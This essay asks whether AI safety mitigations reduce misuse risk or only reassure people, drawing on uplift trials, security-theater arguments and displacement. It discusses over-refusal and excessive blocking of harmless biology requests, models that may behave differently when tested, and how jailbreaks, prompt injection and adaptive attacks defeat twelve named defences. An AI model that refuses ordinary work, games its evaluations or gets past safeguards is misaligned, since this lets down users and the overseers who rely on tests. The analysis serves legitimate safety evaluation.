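# Telling real risk reduction from reassurance in AI safety mitigations

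## What is the difference between reducing risk and reassuring people?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use the models. Any protective measure of this sort, technical or organisational, is a mitigation. Developers say that mitigations make their models safer, and that often seems to be true. But a mitigation can also make people more confident without reducing harm, and the two effects can look much alike from the outside.

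Take the claim "our filter blocks 99% of harmful requests". The number may be perfectly accurate, and someone who wants to know how much harm the filter prevents would still have to ask where the requests came from. If the developer's staff wrote a fixed list of them, the filter may do far worse against an adaptive attack, meaning one that somebody designs with this particular filter in mind. It also matters how often people can try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, a person who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of at least one success, and after 300 attempts the chance is about 95%. (Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from failure, and some requests will fail however often people send them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.)

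A filter's effect on harmless requests matters too. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The developer could still advertise the 99% figure, even though only about one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful.

Figures for a working system are harder to interpret. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique at the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, the technique flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger system flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are much more informative than a bare percentage, but they are measured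 against another AI system's verdicts, so misuse that both systems miss doesn't lower either detection rate. This is a practical concern, because Zhang and colleagues also report that their technique has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### The main safeguards

A safeguard is a technical mitigation meant to keep users from getting harmful output. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes common safeguards and their known limits, as well as measures that act on the training data.

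- Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers show it examples of requests it should decline and reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. Overdoing this leads to "over-refusal", where the model turns away ordinary medical questions.
- Input and output classifiers are models that label a request or an answer as harmful or harmless, so that the system can block it. Some are full language models. Others, known as probes, are small programs that read the main model's internal calculations. Probes cost far less to run but may cope badly with unfamiliar cases.
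- Monitors watch how people use a model and raise flags for a person or another system to act on, sometimes after the user already has the answer.
- Account bans shut out users whom a monitor or a reviewer has caught, so they depend on the detection behind them.
- Data filtering happens before training. Developers remove dangerous material so that the model never learns it. They can't remove everything, because the knowledge of pathogens that might help someone build a weapon also helps people develop vaccines.

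A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. Red teams, people or programs that attack a safeguard to test how strong it is, spend much of their effort looking for jailbreaks. Developers typically layer several safeguards, hoping that a jailbreak that gets past one will fail against the next.

### Risk as a difference between two worlds

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". For deliberate misuse it helps to split this into three factors:

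Risk = number of attempts (N) × chance that an attempt succeeds (p) × damage per success (D)

Risk reduction is the expected harm without the mitigation minus the expected harm with it, all else equal:

Risk reduction = (N₀ × p₀ × D₀) − (N₁ × p₁ × D₁)

Here 0 marks the world without the measure and 1 the world with it. An account ban mostly lowers N, a classifier lowers p, and a good emergency response lowers D. Only one of the two worlds happens, so someone has to estimate the other. Researchers can inform this estimate, called the counterfactual baseline, with uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without an AI model.

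How much harm a filter prevents depends on whether the people it blocks can get help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people a year each ask a model once for help with a fraud, one in ten of those who get help succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Expected harm is $1 million a year. If the developer adds the 99% filter and everyone it blocks gives up, expected harm falls to $10,000. But if 900 of the 1,000 can get equally good help from a web search or a rival model, those 900 still do $900,000 of damage, and the other 100 do about $1,000. The filter then reduces harm by just under 10%, even though its test score is the same.

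Reassuring people makes them more confident that a system is safe, whether or not the risk has fallen. These people may be the public, a regulator, investors or the developer's own managers.

A measure can reduce harm, raise confidence, do both or do neither. Filters that keep ordinary users from stumbling on harmful content probably reduce harm and deserve the confidence they inspire; Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm. A measure can also work while confidence stays low. In *Beyond Security Theater*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) gives the example of plotters in London who planned to attack aircraft with liquid explosives. Police caught them through intelligence work that travellers never saw. His example of a measure that raised confidence without reducing harm is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded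 guns in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Some measures neither reduce risk nor reassure people. Refusal training on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, comes close to this when the attacker is skilled and determined. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. People who know this take little comfort from the training, so they don't rely on it.

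### Security theater

Schneier coined the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Photo ID checks in office buildings are one of his standard examples, since nobody has explained how knowing that a visitor owns an ID card improves security. In his account, frightened people want something done, and politicians respond with visible measures, usually modelled on the last attack. He thinks investigation, intelligence and emergency response work best, and these are largely invisible.

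*The Feeling and Reality of Security* (Schneier, 2008) argues that people's sense of security comes to match reality when they have enough examples to learn from and not too much emotion in the way. Buyers soon find out whether a new burglar alarm works, because burglaries are common and crime rates are public. But if a country with no terrorist attacks installs an antiterrorism system and still has none, people learn little about whether the system works. AI misuse seems to include both kinds of case. Fraud is common enough that a good safeguard's effect might show up in the statistics, but an AI-assisted biological attack would be so rare that years without one would be weak evidence that any particular safeguard works.

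Schneier criticised security theater as waste for years before partly changing his mind. In *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) he described the electronic ankle bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abduction. The United States had about 233 such abductions in 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, so the risk was roughly 1 in 375,000. He concluded that the bracelets mainly serve to calm mothers, and that this is a good reason to have them, because the mothers' fear exceeds the danger. He said much the same about tamper-resistant packaging on medicines, and even about the troops with empty guns. On this view, reassurance is useful when it brings people's feeling of security closer to the reality, and harmful when it makes them feel safer than they are. But by 2009 he was arguing that leaders should reassure people by acting calmly, without security theater.

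It's hard to apply this test to AI. Schneier could defend the bracelets because he knew the abduction rate. No comparable figure exists for the most serious kinds of AI misuse, so nobody can say with much confidence that the public is too afraid. The danger also changes. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reported an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks that if a threat gets worse, people will still feel reassured and underestimate it. This objection fits AI, whose capabilities grow with each release. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with that growth.

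Several researchers have applied the term "security theater" to AI red-teaming. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the practice, found little agreement on what it involves, and concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk therefore verges on security theater. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how red-teaming eases the fears of the public, governments and financial stakeholders, and *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that a company can adjust the exercise to suit its own safety preferences. These arguments concern how companies define and publicise their tests and don't include measurements of harm, so they better support the claim that red-teaming could be theater than the claim that it is. Feffer and Sinha also allow that companies may be using it effectively in private.

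### When false confidence does harm of its own

A measure that reassures people without reducing risk wastes the money spent on it. It does more harm when someone bases a decision on it, and for AI safeguards that decision is often whether to release a model.

Anthropic's recent releases show how the decision to release a model can depend on its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of approved users. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Anthropic judged that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as before, and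 said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. By November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company said explicitly that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to all users.

Whether safeguards reduce risk depends on what the developer would have done without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model without safeguards would cause 100 units of expected harm, releasing it with working safeguards would cause 10, and not releasing it would cause none. Compared with an unguarded release, the safeguards remove 90 units. But if the developer would otherwise not have released the model, building the safeguards and releasing it adds 10 units, or 100 if the safeguards don't work. This comparison leaves out the benefits of release, which may be large, and the possibility that a rival releases something similar anyway.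 Still, if a developer releases a model because it has safeguards, evaluators have to judge those safeguards partly by what happens if they fail.

A measure that creates false confidence can also take resources from a better one. Schneier criticised security theater partly for this reason, arguing that a government that spends billions defending railways has wasted the money if terrorists bomb a shopping mall instead. If an AI developer's limited safety staff work on a visible filter, they have less time to investigate suspicious accounts. Organisations may have their own motives for preferring the filter.

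### How a measure can fail to reduce risk

The most familiar way for a safety measure to fail is for people to get around it. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other participants. They also report that the rate at which one common type of attack succeeded within ten attempts kept falling across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high.

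A safeguard can be hard to bypass and still block the wrong things. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That suggests most of the earlier biology blocks had prevented no harm, and anyone who counted them as averted attacks would have overstated the benefit several times over. Blocking information that is widely available in textbooks also does little to prevent harm, even if the person asking has bad intentions.

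Sometimes a mitigation moves the harm elsewhere. A person whom one model refuses can try another, and open-weight models are an obvious choice. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks. If the substitute is weaker or harder to use, some of the risk reduction remains.

People may also take more risk because they feel protected. A company that trusts its safeguards might give an AI agent access to systems it would otherwise keep closed, which would increase the damage from any failure. For AI safeguards, this effect is plausible but largely unmeasured. The nearest evidence is for "automation bias", the tendency of people who oversee automated systems to trust those systems too much.

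Finally, a monitor can raise alarms that nobody acts on. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow and difficult to scale. If a service has a million harmless conversations a day, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that gives each flagged conversation a priority score, which should help reviewers choose where to start. But if reviewers never reach the serious cases, and those cases aren't blocked automatically, the monitor does little to prevent the harm.

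Little is known about how often each of these failures happens in practice. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms", and that effectiveness varies across time and applications. The full 2026 edition (Bengio et al.), which covers evidence published before December 2025, similarly found that technical safeguards are improving but do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that there is limited evidence of how well they work across the diverse real-world uses of AI. Data on real deployments would help, but developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

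## What would happen without the mitigation?

Nobody can observe what blocked users would have done with the answers. Uplift trials offer the best evidence about this, but they help to judge a safeguard only if they make the right comparison.

### The comparisons a claim of risk reduction needs

A would-be attacker might have only ordinary tools such as search engines and textbooks, or this model without its safeguards, or this model with them, or another AI model. Comparing a different pair of these situations answers a different question.

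| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tools and this model without safeguards | The model's uplift, which is the most its safeguards could remove |
| This model without safeguards and with them | What the safeguards remove if nobody goes elsewhere |
| Ordinary tools and this model with safeguards | The uplift that still gets through |
| The best other AI model and this model without safeguards | What the safeguards remove for someone who switches |

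In an invented example, an attacker has a 2% chance of success with ordinary tools, 10% with the unguarded model, 3% with the guarded one and 8% with the best open-weight model. If attackers stay with the guarded model, the safeguards cut their chance of success by seven percentage points. If they all switch to the open-weight model, the cut is only two points. If they switch and that model has improved enough to give them a 10% chance, the cut is zero, even though the developer has changed nothing and the safeguards block as many requests as before.

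The block rate matters even less if the model doesn't help attackers. If attackers succeed 2% of the time with or without the unguarded model, a perfect filter prevents no harm.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with a web search. It recommends testing at least three groups: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. It then proposes dividing the performance of people with the AI by that of people without it. This ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it can mislead about harm. A rise in success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the second adds a hundred times as many successes per attempt. The three groups also don't compare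 the same model with and without its safeguards, so the design measures the danger of a model better than the benefit of protecting it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that developers can't know how much their mitigations reduce risk, because they never measure the risk itself. Developers typically test whether a model has a dangerous capability and add mitigations if it does. For nine types of cyberattack, Murray and colleagues used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the yearly damage with little or no use of AI, then estimated how AI changes it. By their estimates, current AI raises the expected damage in seven of the nine. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right because their experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers.

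The choice of baseline can also change the answer. When Anthropic assessed the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026, it measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline is useful because if every developer compares its new model only with what rivals already offer, each release may look harmless while the total uplift grows year after year. But the 2023 baseline would exaggerate what one company's safeguards prevent today, because attackers can now use other models.

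### Trials with novices in biology

The largest laboratory trial so far found no clear effect from access to AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they worked without instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with can't replicate by itself. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

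The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

That interval is wide enough to include AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters and AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase that would matter a great deal if the task were a real attack. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers.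 The trial is reassuring by that standard, but much less informative for someone who would worry about a twofold increase.

The finer measures suggest some benefit from AI. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. On assembling DNA, the AI group did slightly worse, 16% against 18%. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a model built after seeing the data, and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

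The trial used AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it gives an idea of how much uplift there was for classifiers to remove, but not of how much they would remove. If the true uplift was close to zero, classifiers on mid-2025 models prevented very little harm from novices like these, however many requests they blocked. If it was near the top of the interval, they may have prevented a lot.

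Results were very different for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions and design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between having AI and not having it. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming skill, worked either with AI throughout or without it. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5% and experts without it 22%.

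AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from AI helping people find the right information, and a safeguard would do little against someone who already has that information.

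Zhang, Knight and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce this kind of use, but the evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests. The figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and it counts everyone who gave no sign of difficulty, whether or not they said they had none. Many of the tasks were ordinary test questions that a developer may never have meant to block, and the study had no group using models without safeguards. The finding still counts against any claim that safeguards on mid-2025 models kept novices away from dual-use biology in general.

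The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains a similar result for a task closer to the real concern. Non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

### Trials with experts

Until recently, companies did little of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial for biological weapons. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan.

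Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a more demanding trial. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos group also did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a protocol free of critical failures. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

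A difference of one failure is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because the groups are small and other factors affect the results. For example, people who used the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, which is better than the Opus 4.6 group, but they had four days to finish rather than three.

In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noted that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. A model without safeguards can evidently waste an attacker's time in this way, and blocking those answers would not prevent any harm.

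Two months later, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgment than before and said that the unguarded model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside group agreed with the company's similar verdict on the next version, but objected that the verdict depended on subjective grading by a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten in some exercises, and found no sign that any third party had checked it. If the unguarded model does give attackers this much help, the safeguards on the public version have far more risk to remove than the safeguards of 2025 did, and their failure would do more harm.

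### A trial in cybersecurity, and how quickly it aged

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of similar size for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people at different skill levels, half of them with AI, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. The effects were mostly too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

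Researchers mostly at the research organisation RAND published the trial in May 2026. Four weeks later, some of the same team updated their assessment in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They compared AI agents with the human participants and concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The trial was probably right about the models it tested, but anyone who used it in June to argue that cyber safeguards had little to prevent would have been relying on results from 2025 models.

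### Why the results differ

The trials used overlapping sets of models, so differences between models explain only part of the gap.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5; later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Classifiers off |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | On |
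| Anthropic | PhD-level biologists writing protocols | Claude Mythos Preview, compared with Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Removed for Mythos Preview |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people attempting cyberattacks | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | On |

The kind of task seems to matter most. A person can pass on a model's answer to a test question without understanding it, but has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors.

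Rates of complete success are also much harder to change than scores on separate questions, because an attacker has to get through every stage, and help with one stage is worth little if they still can't complete another. Measuring complete success is realistic, but it leaves very few successes to count, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the laboratory result.

People may also not have known how to use the models well. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the AI, and in the computer study the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. But more use doesn't reliably help. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells, whereas the UK AI Security Institute says that people who interacted more with the model in its laboratory studies were more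 likely to succeed. The Institute's finding could reflect motivation, since keen participants probably ask more questions and also work harder.

None of the four trials compared a group using a guarded model with a group using the same model unguarded. Together, the trials provide some evidence of how much harm safeguards might prevent, but almost none of how much they actually prevent. Adding the missing comparison group would be fairly cheap once a trial was running.

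### What it takes to run a trial

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, described what he learned from it in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. He thinks people are the scarcer resource, as the study took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year.

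Timing is harder to fix. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new leading models came out while this trial was under way. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that developers can run on every model. He says this works only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards when a later trial gives worrying results, which rules out open-weight models.

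He also warns that trials may underestimate the danger. They measure both the model's abilities and the participants' skill at using it, and both may improve after release as people gain practice and other companies build tools around the model. Still, the results led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents forecast that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were far too high, which suggests that expert intuition is a poor substitute for a measured baseline.

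Righetti's last lesson is that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop and refine. This complicates measuring risk reduction, since a safeguard built early may prevent almost nothing in its first year and still be worth building. If that is a developer's reason for building one, it should say so.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a worrying effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead sets a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, to keep fragile results out of policy. With the same trial size, the stricter threshold makes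 real uplift easier to miss. For biological weapons, Vaccaro and colleagues' approach seems better, provided that researchers don't treat every hint of uplift as established.

The same guidelines list problems specific to AI trials, such as models that change partway through and control groups that use AI anyway. Hong and colleagues had both problems to a small degree. They added two new models during the study, and four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. The second problem will probably get worse. As AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and software, it will be harder to find people who don't use it, and a group without it will resemble real attackers less and less.

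### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics of the laboratory trial think it studied the wrong group. They expect trained people to get dangerous help from AI well before novices do, because trained people know what to ask and can spot wrong answers. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete the whole process, AI may have been helping trained people for years. Past attackers also tended to have expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

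The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Even if a novice with AI is much less likely to succeed than an expert, a small uplift across a very large group could add more risk than a big uplift across a small one. Novices may also gain more from AI than experts do. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic said it helped most where the user knew least, although one cautioned that it may only seem that way because people miss errors outside their own field.

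Evidence from cybersecurity is mixed on whether to focus on novices. The larger gain among novices that Aguirre and colleagues saw on their easiest attack tentatively supports that focus. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (SecurityBrief US, 2026) describes a three-day competition in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them could explain some of this.

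The critics are probably right that expert trials deserve more attention, particularly as an early warning. They are harder to run because experts are scarce and differ greatly from each other, so two small groups may be unequal from the start. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results. Righetti also notes that success is harder to define when the task is to design something new, and that such research needs more careful oversight because it is itself dangerous.

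### Where blocked users go

All of this assumes that people who meet a safeguard give up. Some will try another model instead, which criminologists would call displacement. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent models fell to simple, publicly known attacks while others took specialists many hours to break, and that protection was usually stronger for biology than for other subjects. It also estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed models in capability. These findings show that people have the opportunity to switch, but not that they do, and how many switch is largely unknown.

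In the study by Aguirre and colleagues, a model refused a request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. Participants had no reason to fear a ban or the police, so real attackers might give up sooner, but they might also be more determined. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that refusals may send determined users elsewhere because they are easy to recognise, and that a plausible but wrong answer might deter people better. They didn't test this, and a model that misleads suspected attackers will sometimes mislead honest researchers.

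Sometimes the developer supplies the substitute. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The right measure of the classifiers' benefit for those users is then how much less help they get from Opus 4.8, taking its refusals into account, than they would have gotten from Fable 5.

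Outside AI, displacement is real but usually incomplete. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. This is worrying because terrorists are more like the people AI safeguards are meant to stop than ordinary criminals are. The record is better for everyday crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. It found signs of displacement in 26% of observations, while in 27% crime also fell in places or forms that the measure didn't target. But switching to another AI model takes much less effort than finding another neighbourhood to burgle, so displacement may well be more common with AI.

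The best argument for safeguards that people can get around is that delay and effort still deter some people. The cyber trial gives this some indirect support. AI helped novices most with the first steps of an attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If that is how AI helps, a refusal at the start could stop casual attackers who would never have started without AI, even if committed ones switch to another model.

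Delay can also help society as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but argues that strong ones on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability and most attackers can't yet use it. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind, so that period may be short. The safeguard mostly postpones the harm unless someone uses the time, for instance to fix vulnerable software or improve screening of DNA orders.

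### Do protected people take more risks?

People may also respond to a safeguard by being less careful, which economists call risk compensation. In the classic example, Sam Peltzman (1975) argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that drivers in safer cars drove more dangerously, so fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did, and the rules saved few lives overall. Later studies have mostly been more favorable to safety measures. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat belt laws reduced deaths and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly.

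There is even less evidence for AI. None of the uplift trials varied what participants believed about a model's safeguards, so they cannot show whether that belief makes people careless. Evidence on how people adapt to new controls is thin even where records are plentiful. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew on 230 publications and institutional records about AI in scientific publishing. It found that the rules journals and conferences had introduced were well documented, but there was much less information on how authors responded.

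The car studies are an imperfect guide to AI agents, because a driver who takes more risks in a safer car can feel the speed and see the road, while a company that has given an agent too much access may see no sign of danger until something goes wrong. Researchers could test directly whether knowing about safeguards leads staff to grant an agent more access. They would give two groups the same agent, tell only one group about its safeguards, and compare how much access each group grants.

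## Why do safeguards that pass their tests fail in use?

People usually trust a safeguard because it did well in testing, but it can do much worse once people use the product, for any of three reasons. A typical test is a fixed list of harmful requests, while real attackers can learn from their failures. The requests on the list may also look unlike real misuse. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

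When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests, or evals, that somebody built. The company makes this point itself in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) and adds that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it."

The usual score for a safeguard is the attack success rate. This can mean either the share of attempts that get through or the share of harmful goals that an attacker eventually reaches, and the two can differ greatly. If an attacker tries each of 100 goals ten times and succeeds once on 50 of them, the rate is 5% by attempts and 50% by goals.

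### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers, which are programs that sort images into categories. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Many teams published defences, and other researchers kept breaking them, often with variants of simple, familiar attacks. Two well-known papers on this are *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr and colleagues (2020). The 2018 title refers to defences that stop the standard attack program from working properly without making the classifier much harder to fool. A team that tests such a defence with the standard program will see the attack fail and may wrongly conclude that the defence works.

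Defending image classifiers against altered images is an unusually well-defined security problem. Researchers can state the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can do, in a single line. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give the example of an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 and who succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Even so, they describe the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. With a language model, the attacker can type anything, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. Rando and colleagues therefore warn that another decade of research may bring little meaningful progress.

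### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The most thorough evidence on language models comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; later published at USENIX Security 2026). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, and none of the 12 withstood the attacks.

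Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts against its user.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to or rearranges the instructions the model receives | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
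| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ every case tried, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Screens inputs or outputs with a separate classifier | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | PIGuard 71%, the others above 90% |
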